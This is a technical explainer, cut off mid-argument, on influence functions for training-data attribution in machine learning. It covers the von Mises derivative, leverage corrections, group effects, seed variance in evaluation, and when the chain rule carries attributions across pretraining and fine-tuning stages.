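# Influence functions and training-data attribution: whether the chain rule carries attributions through multi-stage pipelines

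## What it means to attribute a model's output to its training data

Training-data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. For example, if a language model gives a wrong date, its developer may want to know which of many millions of training texts are responsible. Attribution helps people find mislabelled or poisoned data and decide what to train on next. It is also relevant to copyright disputes and to paying the people who supply data, as Wang, Song and colleagues note in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024).

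In this literature, a training example is usually considered responsible for an output to the extent that the output would have differed without it. Retraining the model without the example would measure this directly, but it takes a full training run for every example. Influence functions, which statisticians developed for much simpler models, replace the retraining with a derivative, the rate at which a result changes as one data point gains weight.

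### A trained model as a function of its data

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which form a vector $\theta$. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ says how badly the model with those parameters does on an example $z$. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text, so likely texts have low loss. Training on examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

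$$L(\theta; w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

The numbers $w_i$ are the data weights. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Setting $w_i$ to 0 removes example $i$, and setting it to 2 counts that example's loss twice. Because a weight can vary continuously, unlike the choice to include or exclude an example, we can differentiate with respect to it.

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the vector of the loss's slopes, one per parameter, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. The Hessian $H = \nabla^2_\theta L$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the parameters move. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss in different directions. The classical influence formula contains the inverse of the Hessian because the same pull from a training example moves the parameters much further in directions of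 low curvature than in directions of high curvature.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the whole procedure as two functions, and their notation is convenient. The learning algorithm $A$ takes the data weights and returns trained parameters; everything else about training, such as the architecture, the optimizer and the learning rate, is part of $A$. The measurement $\phi$ takes the parameters and returns the one number whose origin is in question, for instance the loss on a particular test example. The model output is then

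$$f(w) = \phi(A(w)).$$

Even a model with a single stage of training is a composition of two functions, one from data weights to parameters and one from parameters to a measurement. The chain rule applies if both are differentiable. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses this split. The influence of every training example on a measurement is the measurement's gradient with respect to the parameters, multiplied by the matrix of derivatives of each parameter with respect to each data weight. The matrix takes more computation than the gradient, but it is the same for every measurement.

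The leave-one-out effect of example $i$ is the change in the measurement after removal and retraining, $f(\mathbf{1}-e_i)-f(\mathbf{1})$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones and $e_i$ has a single 1 in position $i$. Influence is the derivative $\partial f/\partial w_i$, the effect of *more* weight, so it predicts a leave-one-out effect of $-\partial f/\partial w_i$. (Published definitions differ on the sign.)

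A small example shows how the derivative compares with the actual effect of removing a training example. Let the data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, let the model be a single number $\theta$, and let the loss be squared error. Training returns the weighted mean, which is 4 when every example has weight 1. The measurement $f$ is the squared error on a test value of 5, so $f(\mathbf{1}) = 1$. The parameter responds to the weight of example $y_i$ at the rate $(y_i-4)/4$, and the measurement responds to the parameter at the rate $2(4-5)=-2$. For the example 3, the product is $+0.5$, so the derivative predicts that removal will lower the test error by 0.5. Retraining lowers it by 0.56. For the example 10, the product is $-3$, which predicts a rise of 3, but the error actually rises by 8. The derivative is correct in both cases, but it only approximates the effect of small changes, and removing 10 moves the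 mean from 4 to 2.

For a group $S$ of examples, the linear prediction adds up the individual ones:

$$f(\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{1}_S) - f(\mathbf{1}) \approx -\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

Estimating a group's effect by adding up its members' individual effects takes little compute, because one set of derivatives covers every possible group. But it can miss effects that members have only in combination. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a toy function of four groups of data that equals 1 as long as the training set keeps at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any single group leaves the value at 1, so every leave-one-out effect is zero, and their sum can't reveal that removing groups 1 and 2 together would change the value. Two documents that state the same fact may well be redundant in the same way.

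### Pipelines with several stages

Developers rarely train a language model in one go. They pretrain it on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set, for example of instructions with good replies. A stage is one step of such a pipeline, with its own data and its own objective, whose output is the next step's input. With weights $w_1$ on the pretraining data and $w_2$ on the fine-tuning data,

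$$\theta_1 = A_1(w_1),\qquad \theta_2 = A_2(\theta_1, w_2),\qquad f(w_1,w_2) = \phi(\theta_2).$$

The pretraining data affect the final measurement only through $\theta_1$, the state in which fine-tuning begins. That state can have a large effect on the result. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of 86 million parameters on either computer code or web text, with no arithmetic in either, and then gave both a matched 800-step phase of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 held-out problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. An attribution computed only over the arithmetic phase cannot account for this difference because it takes the starting point as given.

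Pooling the data from two training stages does not help much either. Bae, Lin and colleagues point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) that a classical influence function on the combined data assumes the final parameters are optimal for both datasets. Networks tend to forget earlier data while they train on later data, so this assumption is doubtful for multi-stage pipelines.

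### This run, or runs on average

So far we have treated $A$ as a function, so the same weights always give the same parameters, but real training involves chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) lists three sources of it for image classifiers: the initial parameters, the order of the data, and random alterations of the training images. Fixing all three makes training deterministic. Letting any one of them vary produces about the same spread of results as letting all three vary. Across 4,000 runs that differed only in initialization, the standard deviation was 0.158%, compared with 0.160% when everything varied. In short training runs, slightly changing a single initial parameter was enough to make two networks disagree on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions.

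Here $\xi$ denotes all these random choices and $A(w,\xi)$ denotes the resulting parameters. The question "What if this example had been missing?" then has two readings. The single-run question is how this particular run would have ended with different data and the same $\xi$. The average-run question is how the measurement would change on average over $\xi$ if one trained from scratch many times with the example and many times without it.

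Wang and colleagues study a version of the single-run question by removing an example from the one step that used it and keeping the initialization and all other batches unchanged. Large language models are often trained on each text only once, and the text's effect can depend on whether this happens early or late in training. The classical influence function ignores this timing and gives identical copies of a text the same score. In a 410-million-parameter language model, their estimates of influence were briefly high at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose again towards the end.

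Much work on attribution addresses the average-run question instead. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) states that its framework studies "model classes, not specific models". The average-run question suits someone deciding whether to buy or delete data before the next training run, while the single-run question is more relevant to someone investigating why a model already in use produced a certain sentence.

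An average-run prediction cannot stand in for a single-run one, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that removing a certain example raises the test loss by 1 in half of all runs and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero. A method that is perfect on the average-run question predicts zero, and it is wrong about every run there is. Ilyas and Engstrom put the general point as a decomposition. For any prediction $\hat f(w)$ that depends on the data alone,

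$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)],$$

with expectations over $\xi$. A better method can shrink the first term to zero. The second term does not contain $\hat f$ at all, so no method of this kind can touch it. To get rid of it one must tell the method which run is at issue. The implication does hold in the other direction: someone who can predict each single run correctly can average those predictions over many seeds and so answer the average-run question too.

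The gap is large in practice. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compares leave-one-out scores between networks that differ only in initialization, data order or batch size, and finds average correlations below 0.15. Lee and colleagues used a far more accurate method, whose rankings of training blocks agreed closely with retraining within one run, over windows of 100 training steps. When they ranked the same blocks in runs with a different seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings correlated at 0.09 or less. Coarser patterns did carry over between runs. In every run, worked examples and bare arithmetic facts were over-represented among the most helpful blocks, and equally among the most harmful.

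Single-run effects are not necessarily more "real" than average effects. If nudging one initial weight changes 7% of predictions, removing an example may also change many predictions for reasons that have little to do with what the example contained. Averaging over runs removes such changes, but the average effect of one example is usually tiny compared with the noise between runs, and Bae and colleagues describe estimates of it as unreliable for this reason. Averages can also hide an example's effect on how much predictions vary between runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) shows a small regression problem in which removing one data point barely moves the average prediction but makes the predictions of different runs scatter widely.

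Some ambiguity remains even when the training run is fixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that influence has a definite value only once one specifies the behaviour, the intervention and the process that produces the alternative model. In a logistic regression small enough for them to compute the alternatives accurately, removing examples and giving them extra weight produced different rankings. The ranking from a single extra training step had almost no correlation with the ranking from full re-optimization. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree even when both are accurate.

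### Checking an attribution

Retraining without each example in turn is the obvious test, but it takes too much computation and, for neural networks, the results are too noisy. Researchers mostly remove random subsets instead, since these have larger effects. The standard measure for attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced, building on the datamodels work. To compute it, researchers draw perhaps a hundred random subsets of the training data and retrain the model on each. For every subset, they record the actual measurement and the value the attribution method predicts, usually by adding up the scores of individual examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists, averaged over many test examples. A score of 1 means the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means it does no better than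 chance.

The evidence that additive predictions work for deep networks is empirical. Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and fitted a linear function to predict a model's output from which images were in its training set. The predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average output on new subsets.

The retraining procedure determines which of the two questions an LDS tests. The single-run question requires retraining with the original initialization and data order, while the average-run question requires retraining several times per subset with different seeds and averaging the results. Using too few seeds lowers the average-run score. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show that if $\lambda$ is the variance between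 seeds divided by the variance between subsets, then using $R$ retrainings per subset multiplies the true (Pearson) correlation by $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. They estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, so a perfect average-run method would score about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. On a text-classification task with $\lambda = 0.19$, it would score 0.92 and 0.98. An LDS of 0.5 may therefore come from a mediocre method or from a good one tested against noisy retraining results, and scores from single-run and average-run tests are not directly comparable.

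The LDS has limitations even without noise. It uses only ranks, so a method can score well while its predicted effects are far too large or too small. It also uses random subsets, whereas a user may care about removing the fifty examples a method ranks highest. Some researchers therefore also delete the top-ranked examples, retrain, and check whether the prediction changes. Ilyas, Park and colleagues could get half of the CIFAR-10 test images misclassified by deleting, for each one, fewer than 200 chosen images from the 50,000 in the training set.

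All of these tests differ in kind from checking whether the top-ranked examples look relevant, which is weak evidence that they caused the output. A text can state a fact without being the reason the model produces it, because the model may have learned the fact from other texts. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early training text on quantum computing. Its influence on the final model shrinks if many similar texts come later but stays strong if it remains one of only a few, even though it is equally relevant to a question about quantum computing in both cases. Bae and colleagues also caution that success at tasks such as retrieving factual knowledge often has no clear connection to counterfactual prediction.

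Two questions are now precise enough to ask. Does the derivative of $f$ attribute a model's outputs to its training data? For that the derivative has to exist, someone has to compute it accurately, and it has to predict what happens when data are really removed; for the value 10 among the four numbers, the derivative existed and was exact, and it still missed most of the effect. And where training has several stages, do the derivatives of successive stages multiply, so that

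$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_1} = \nabla\phi(\theta_2)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial A_2}{\partial \theta_1}\,\frac{\partial A_1}{\partial w_1}$$

leads from a fine-tuned model's answer back to a text in its pretraining data?

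## The von Mises derivative and the influence function

The derivative with respect to a data weight is a special case of one that statisticians define for anything computed from a distribution. A functional $T$ takes a whole distribution and returns, for example, its mean, its median, or the parameters of a model trained on it. A dataset also counts as a distribution, the empirical distribution $P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each example. To see how sensitive $T$ is to a data point $z$, start from a distribution $P$ and mix in a little of the point mass $\delta_z$, which has all its probability on $z$:

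$$P_t = (1-t)P + t\,\delta_z, \qquad \mathrm{IF}(z;T,P)=\frac{d}{dt}\,T(P_t)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

This is the von Mises derivative of $T$ at $P$ toward $\delta_z$. As a function of $z$, it is the influence function. For a dataset, it equals $n$ times the derivative with respect to the data weight $w_i$, because raising one weight from $1$ to $1+s$ corresponds to $t \approx s/n$.

The derivative gives the first term of a Taylor series for functionals, the von Mises expansion. For another distribution $Q$,

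$$T(Q) = T(P) + \int \mathrm{IF}(z;T,P)\,dQ(z) + R,$$

where the remainder $R$ is everything that the linear term misses. If $Q$ is the empirical distribution of a sample from $P$, the integral is simply the average influence of the sampled points. The textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* warns that the definition above does not guarantee a small remainder. The derivative follows one fixed direction, whereas the direction from $P$ to $P_n$ changes with every sample. A stronger condition, Hadamard differentiability, closes this gap.

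Von Mises (1947) introduced the expansion in *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Differentiable Statistical Functions* to find the large-sample distributions of statistics. If a statistic behaves like an average of independent terms, the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal in large samples, with a variance equal to the variance of the influence function divided by $n$. Boos and Serfling (1980), in *A Note on Differentials and the CLT and LIL for Statistical Functions*, credit von Mises with the first detailed study of statistics as functionals. Hampel (1974) used the same derivative to study local robustness, meaning how far slightly wrong data can move an estimate. Data attribution uses the derivative to predict the effect of removing one particular observation, and neither of these earlier uses requires that prediction to be accurate.

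### The mean and a quantile

For the mean, $T(P_t) = (1-t)\mu + tz$, so the influence function is $z-\mu$. Since $T(P_t)$ is linear in $t$, the expansion has no remainder. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 and spreading its probability over the other three corresponds to $t=-1/3$. This moves the mean by $-\tfrac13(10-4) = -2$, the same change that retraining gives. The data-weight derivative gave only $-1.5$ because it uses $t=-1/4$.

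This accounts for part of the gap in that example between the predicted rise of 3 in the squared test error and the actual rise of 8. With the correct step of $-2$ for the mean, the linear prediction becomes 4. The remaining 4 of the actual rise comes from the curvature of the squared error.

The influence function of the mean is also unbounded, so a single observation far enough away can move the mean by any amount. Hampel's later overview, *Robust statistics* (2001), pairs the influence function, a local measure, with a global one, the breakdown point. This is the largest fraction of the data that can be arbitrarily wrong before an estimator becomes totally unreliable. It is 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median.

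Now let $q$ be the $p$-th quantile of a distribution with cumulative distribution function $F$ and density $f$, so that $F(q)=p$. After mixing in some of the point mass, the new quantile $q_t$ satisfies

$$p = (1-t)F(q_t) + t\,\mathbf{1}\{z\le q_t\}.$$

Differentiating at $t=0$ and solving for the derivative of $q_t$ gives

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \frac{p-\mathbf{1}\{z\le q\}}{f(q)}.$$

This is a step function. Any extra observation above the quantile raises it at the same rate, regardless of distance, and any observation below lowers it at a constant rate. The effect of an observation exactly at the quantile is unstable, because an arbitrarily small shift in the observation's position flips the sign of the effect.

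The quantile formula needs a density, which a finite dataset does not have. For the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2. It stays at 2 as the weight of the 9 rises from 1 towards 2, and jumps to 9 once the weight passes 2. The derivative at weight 1 is zero, so it does not predict the jump. Some other functionals have no influence function. Mukhin's *Kernel von Mises Formula of the Influence Function* gives the example of a distribution's density at a single point, which in general does not vary smoothly enough with the distribution.

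### Parameters at a minimum

Nobody can write down the parameters of a logistic regression as an explicit formula in the data, but they satisfy a condition: at the minimum of the training loss, the gradient is zero. That is enough to find the influence function. Let $\theta(P)$ be the parameters that minimize the average loss under $P$, so that

$$\int \nabla_\theta \ell(u;\theta(P))\,dP(u) = 0.$$

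Write $\theta_t$ for the minimizer under $P_t$, and $\theta$ for the minimizer at $t=0$. The same condition must hold at every small $t$:

$$(1-t)\int \nabla_\theta \ell(u;\theta_t)\,dP(u) + t\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta_t) = 0.$$

The left side is zero for all $t$, so its derivative is zero as well. At $t=0$ the derivative has three parts. The factor $(1-t)$ contributes minus the average gradient at $\theta$, which is zero because $\theta$ is a minimum. The movement of $\theta_t$ inside the integral contributes the Hessian $H$ times $d\theta_t/dt$. The last term contributes the gradient at the new point. (The movement of $\theta_t$ inside this last term does not matter yet, because $t$ multiplies it.) What remains is

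$$H\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} + \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{IF}(z;\theta,P) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta).$$

The derivation assumes that $\theta_t$ exists and moves smoothly with $t$. The implicit function theorem guarantees this near $t=0$ if the gradient is continuously differentiable and $H$ is invertible, which is why the result is called the implicit derivative here. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, derives the formula the same way but also assumes that $\theta$ is a global minimum. The theorem applies only to the solution near $\theta$, and the extra assumption helps ensure that retraining reaches that solution. This issue does not arise with a strictly convex loss, which has at most one minimum. Deep networks generally violate these conditions.

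To get from parameters to a measurement $\phi$, multiply by the measurement's gradient:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\phi(\theta_t)\Big|_{t=0} = -\nabla\phi(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta).$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the derivative with respect to the data weight, and reversing the sign gives the predicted effect of removing the training example. If $\phi$ is a test loss whose gradient points the same way as the example's gradient after the inverse Hessian rescales the directions, extra weight on the example lowers the loss and removing the example raises it.

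### From statistics to machine learning

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this formula to machine learning. Computing and inverting a Hessian for $p$ parameters takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, which is too many for a large model. Koh and Liang instead solved for the vector $H^{-1}\nabla\phi$ with iterative methods that need only Hessian-vector products. They did this once for each test example, and the influence of each training example then took one gradient and one dot product.

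Their experiments with logistic regression also show the effect of the inverse Hessian. In a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving it out makes every training 7 look helpful for classifying a test 7, though many were harmful. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so all the images overlap to some degree. The training gradient also gives more influence to examples that the model fits badly.

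Koh and Liang checked the formula against retraining, using a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They picked a misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. This was a favourable setting, since the loss was convex and regularized (with a penalty on large parameters) and each retraining left out only one image. They also reported a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network, but it had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from the already trained parameters instead of from scratch.

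### A derivative is not a removal

Even in a convex problem the prediction can be far off. Consider fitting a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$, to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6) by least squares. The slope is

$$\theta=\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{23}{14}\approx 1.643.$$

The line misses the third point by $r = 6-3\theta\approx1.071$. With squared error as the loss, the implicit derivative of $\theta$ with respect to this point's weight is $x_3r/\sum x_i^2 = 3.214/14 = 0.230$, so the predicted change in $\theta$ from removing the point is $-0.230$. The other two points lie on a line of slope 1, so the actual change is $-0.643$.

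The reason is visible in the slope as a function of the third point's weight $w$:

$$\theta(w) = \frac{5+18w}{5+9w},\qquad \theta'(w) = \frac{45}{(5+9w)^2}.$$

The derivative is 0.230 at $w=1$ and grows to 1.8 as the weight falls to 0. The third point contributes 9 of the total of 14 in $\sum x_i^2$, which is proportional to the curvature of the loss. Reducing the point's weight therefore lowers the curvature, so each further reduction of the same size moves the slope more.

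The share of the curvature that one example supplies is its leverage, $h_i = x_i^2/\sum_j x_j^2$, or $x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$ with several features, where $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the examples. In least squares the actual change in the parameters is exactly the predicted change divided by $1-h_i$:

| Point removed | Leverage | Predicted change in slope | Actual change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
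| (1,1) | 1/14 | +0.046 | +0.049 | 1.08 |
| (2,2) | 4/14 | +0.184 | +0.257 | 1.40 |
| (3,6) | 9/14 | −0.230 | −0.643 | 2.80 |

This problem is smooth and convex, the minimum is exact, and the derivative exists and contains no numerical error. The whole discrepancy is therefore the remainder. In the expansion $1/(1-h) = 1+h+h^2+\dots$, the derivative gives the 1 and the remainder is the rest of the series.

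The error can be even larger when the measurement is also curved. Removing the third point from the training set raises its squared error from 1.15 to 9, an increase of 7.85. The influence function predicts an increase of 1.48. Using the correct change in slope but treating the measurement as linear gives 4.13. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) shows that, for an example's own loss, the influence function captures only a fraction of about $2(1-h)^2$ of the true change as $h$ approaches 1.

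In least squares without regularization, the leverages add up to the number of parameters $d$, so the average leverage over $n$ examples is $d/n$. This average is negligible when there are few parameters and many examples, as in classical statistics, and large when $d$ and $n$ are comparable. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) therefore describes the leave-one-out change using the Hessian computed on the data that remain after removal.

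A single Newton step extends the same correction to other convex losses. The step starts from the full-data parameters and moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss on the remaining data. This is exact for least squares but leaves an error for logistic regression, because the curvature also changes as the parameters move. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) use the Newton step for each single example, which in logistic regression amounts to dividing the influence by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is a generalized leverage. When they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data in several classification tasks and retrained, the rescaled predictions were close to the true effects, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. On a task with 1,800 images and 2,048 features, the ordinary influence function became accurate only under strong regularization,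 which adds curvature that remains when examples are removed.

How fast does the error grow? Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, answer this for logistic regression with Gaussian features. When $k$ random examples leave the training set, and both $k$ and $d$ are much smaller than $\sqrt n$, the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step is of order

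$$\frac{\sqrt{kd}\,(k+d)}{n^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The effect itself is typically of order $\sqrt{kd}/n$, so the influence function misses a fraction of roughly $(k+d)/n$. The part $d/n$ is the average leverage of one example, and $k/n$ is the share of the data removed. A large dataset therefore makes single removals easy to predict, but it does not help with a group that makes up a fixed fraction of the data.

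### Groups of examples

The linear prediction for a group is the sum of its members' influences, which leaves out how the members interact. Suppose nine copies of (1,2) replace the point (3,6) in the example. The fitted slope is still 1.643, but each copy has a leverage of only 1/14. The derivative predicts that removing one copy will change the slope by $-0.0255$, and the actual change is $-0.0275$. Removing all nine changes it by $-0.643$, as before, but the nine influences again sum to only $-0.230$. Even the nine *exact* leave-one-out effects sum to only $-0.247$, so rescaling each example by its own leverage does not help much here. The error comes from the copies' combined leverage, because when one copy is removed, the others keep the slope close to its old value. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee for rescaled influence functions accordingly requires different examples to be nearly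 unrelated in their gradients and curvatures.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much this matters on real data. They trained regularized logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Most of the groups were deliberately coherent, for example clusters of similar examples or examples that all had a large influence on the same test point, to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible. The rank correlation between summed influences and actual effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99. The sizes were often badly wrong, and mostly too small. (The exception was groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss.)

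Koh and colleagues' analysis explains how summed influence can underestimate a group's actual effect and still rank groups well. For $k$ copies of a single example with leverage $h$, the Newton step, which was close to the actual effect in most of their experiments, equals the summed influence multiplied by $1/(1-kh)$. This factor is at least 1, so the sum is too small. If the factor is similar for all groups, or larger for groups with larger influence, the ranking is preserved. The ranking breaks down when some groups supply nearly all the curvature in their direction and others do not. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which influence and the Newton step ranked groups quite differently, and other data in which the two had opposite signs. Their theory permits much weaker correlations than they found, and they leave open why the correlations on real data are so strong.

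The result also held for groups that already existed in the data. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid contributors, the summed influence of each contributor's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with their actual effect, depending on the genre of text. The most prolific contributor had written 35,000 examples. The influence function suggested that these examples made the model worse overall, and retraining without them confirmed it.

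Summed influences can rank groups well by their effect but estimate the size of those effects poorly. A linear datamodeling score cannot detect errors in size, which are serious for someone who wants to pay contributors in proportion to their effect or to know whether deleting a group would change a decision.

The next term of the expansion repairs part of the error. For the removal of a group $S$ it is

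$$\frac12\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

The terms with $i\ne j$ measure how removing one example changes the effect of removing another. A group of $k$ examples has about $k^2$ such terms, so in a large group they can matter even when each is tiny. With the nine copies, the second-order term adds $-0.148$, of which $-0.131$ comes from pairs of different copies. The prediction improves from $-0.230$ to $-0.377$, still well short of $-0.643$. In the earlier toy function of four data groups, the effect of removing groups 1 and 2 together comes entirely from this kind of interaction.

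Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derive a version that keeps the total weight of the data constant, so the other examples gain weight as the group loses it. If the group makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, and $\theta^{(1)}$ is the first-order response of the parameters to more weight on the group, the second-order term is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(I-H^{-1}H_S\right)\theta^{(1)},$$

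where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_S$ is the average Hessian over the group. The formula assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small. The correction vanishes when the group has the same average curvature as the whole dataset, and it is large when the group is big and unusual. For the removal of (3,6), the first-order prediction with constant total weight is $-0.344$, and the second-order term brings it to $-0.504$. In a logistic regression on MNIST with half of the training data removed, Basu and colleagues report that the second-order term improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55%.

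First-order influences are additive, so one can find the group of a given size with the largest predicted effect by sorting the examples and taking the top of the list. Sorting no longer works once the estimate includes interactions between pairs, and a full Newton step requires a new inverse Hessian for every group. Basu and colleagues also tried first- and second-order influence on deep neural networks, where neither gave good estimates across different groups.

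## When the chain rule holds for functionals

In two-stage training, the output of one map becomes the input of another. For functions of a single number, the chain rule requires only that both functions have a derivative. For functionals, having a von Mises derivative is not enough, because that derivative measures change along one straight line, whereas the output of the first stage usually follows a curve as the data change. The second stage must therefore be differentiable along curves as well.

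### Three kinds of differentiability

Let $U$ be a map between two normed spaces, where every change $h$ has a size $\|h\|$. Its inputs can be distributions, data weights or parameters. Let $U'_x$ be a continuous linear map that gives a rate of change at the point $x$ for each direction $h$. The three definitions differ in which small changes this linear map has to approximate.

$U$ is Gateaux differentiable at $x$ if the approximation works along every fixed direction:

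$$\frac{U(x+th)-U(x)}{t}\;\to\;U'_x(h)\qquad\text{as } t\to 0.$$

It is Hadamard differentiable if the same limit holds when the direction shifts along the way but settles down:

$$\frac{U(x+th_t)-U(x)}{t}\;\to\;U'_x(h)\qquad\text{whenever } t\to0 \text{ and } h_t\to h.$$

It is Fréchet differentiable if the error is small relative to the size of the change, regardless of direction:

$$\frac{\|U(x+h)-U(x)-U'_x(h)\|}{\|h\|}\;\to\;0\qquad\text{as } \|h\|\to0.$$

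Fréchet differentiability implies Hadamard differentiability, because the change $th_t$ has a size of order $t$. Hadamard differentiability implies Gateaux differentiability, because $h_t=h$ is a special case. Gateaux differentiability implies that the von Mises derivative exists, because that derivative uses only the direction $\delta_z-P$. Werner (2019), in *Asymptotic linear expansion of regularized M-estimators*, distinguishes the first three by the sets of directions over which the error must vanish uniformly: finite sets for Gateaux, compact sets for Hadamard and bounded sets for Fréchet. In finite-dimensional spaces every closed and bounded set is compact, so Hadamard and Fréchet differentiability coincide.

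Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, proved these implications in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Writing out the definitions in full revealed two points that informal treatments can obscure. First, the limits along separate directions need not form a linear map, so linearity is an extra assumption. For example, the function $x^2y/(x^2+y^2)$, with the value 0 at the origin, has slope 0 there along each axis but slope $1/2$ in the direction $(1,1)$. If $x$ and $y$ were changes in the weights of two training examples, each example would have zero influence on its own, but the pair would have nonzero influence, however small the changes. Adding up influences over a group therefore relies on linearity.

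Second, whether a functional is differentiable depends on how we measure the distance between distributions. Werner notes that even the mean is not Hadamard differentiable if the distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. Moving a probability of 0.001 out to the value 1,000,000 changes the distribution function by at most 0.001 but changes the mean by about 1,000.

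Data attribution largely avoids this second problem. A training set has finitely many weights and a model has finitely many parameters, so Hadamard differentiability reduces to total differentiability from multivariable calculus. The first problem remains, because even a function of two variables can have a derivative in every direction without being totally differentiable.

### The theorem and its proof

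The chain rule for Hadamard-differentiable maps, as *Functional Delta Method* states it, concerns an inner map $S$ and an outer map $U$. If $S$ is Hadamard differentiable at $x$ and $U$ is Hadamard differentiable at $S(x)$, then the composition $U\circ S$ is Hadamard differentiable at $x$, with derivative

$$(U\circ S)'_x(h) = U'_{S(x)}\big(S'_x(h)\big).$$

In finite dimensions, this means multiplying the two matrices of partial derivatives.

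The proof is short. Take any directions $h_t\to h$, and let $d_t$ be the average rate at which the inner map moves over the step $t$:

$$d_t=\frac{S(x+th_t)-S(x)}{t}.$$

Then $S(x+th_t)$ equals $S(x)+t\,d_t$ exactly, and so

$$\frac{U(S(x+th_t))-U(S(x))}{t}=\frac{U(S(x)+t\,d_t)-U(S(x))}{t}.\qquad(*)$$

Because $S$ is Hadamard differentiable, $d_t$ approaches $S'_x(h)$. Because $U$ is Hadamard differentiable, the right side of $(*)$ then approaches $U'_{S(x)}(S'_x(h))$, which completes the proof.

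Line $(*)$ requires $U$ to be differentiable along changing directions, because the outer map is perturbed in the direction $d_t$, which generally changes with $t$ even if $h_t$ stays fixed. Gateaux differentiability of $U$ is not enough, since it covers only fixed directions. The inner map can satisfy a weaker condition. To trace a single data point, we change the data in one fixed direction, so we only need $d_t$ to converge, which an ordinary von Mises derivative ensures. Every later stage needs differentiability along changing directions because its input moves along a curve.

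Werner adds that, of the three kinds of differentiability, Hadamard is the weakest for which the chain rule holds in general. The rule can hold even when the derivative is not linear. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) proves a version for one-sided derivatives, which covers functions with kinks, such as the maximum of two numbers. At a kink, the effect of adding weight need not be the opposite of the effect of removing it.

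### Why directional derivatives are too weak

A function of two variables shows what goes wrong. Let $g(x,y)=1$ when $y=x^2$ and $x\neq0$, and let $g(x,y)=0$ otherwise. A straight line through the origin meets the parabola $y=x^2$ at most once away from the origin, so $g$ is 0 along the line near the origin. Every directional derivative of $g$ at the origin is therefore 0, so the directional derivatives form a linear map.

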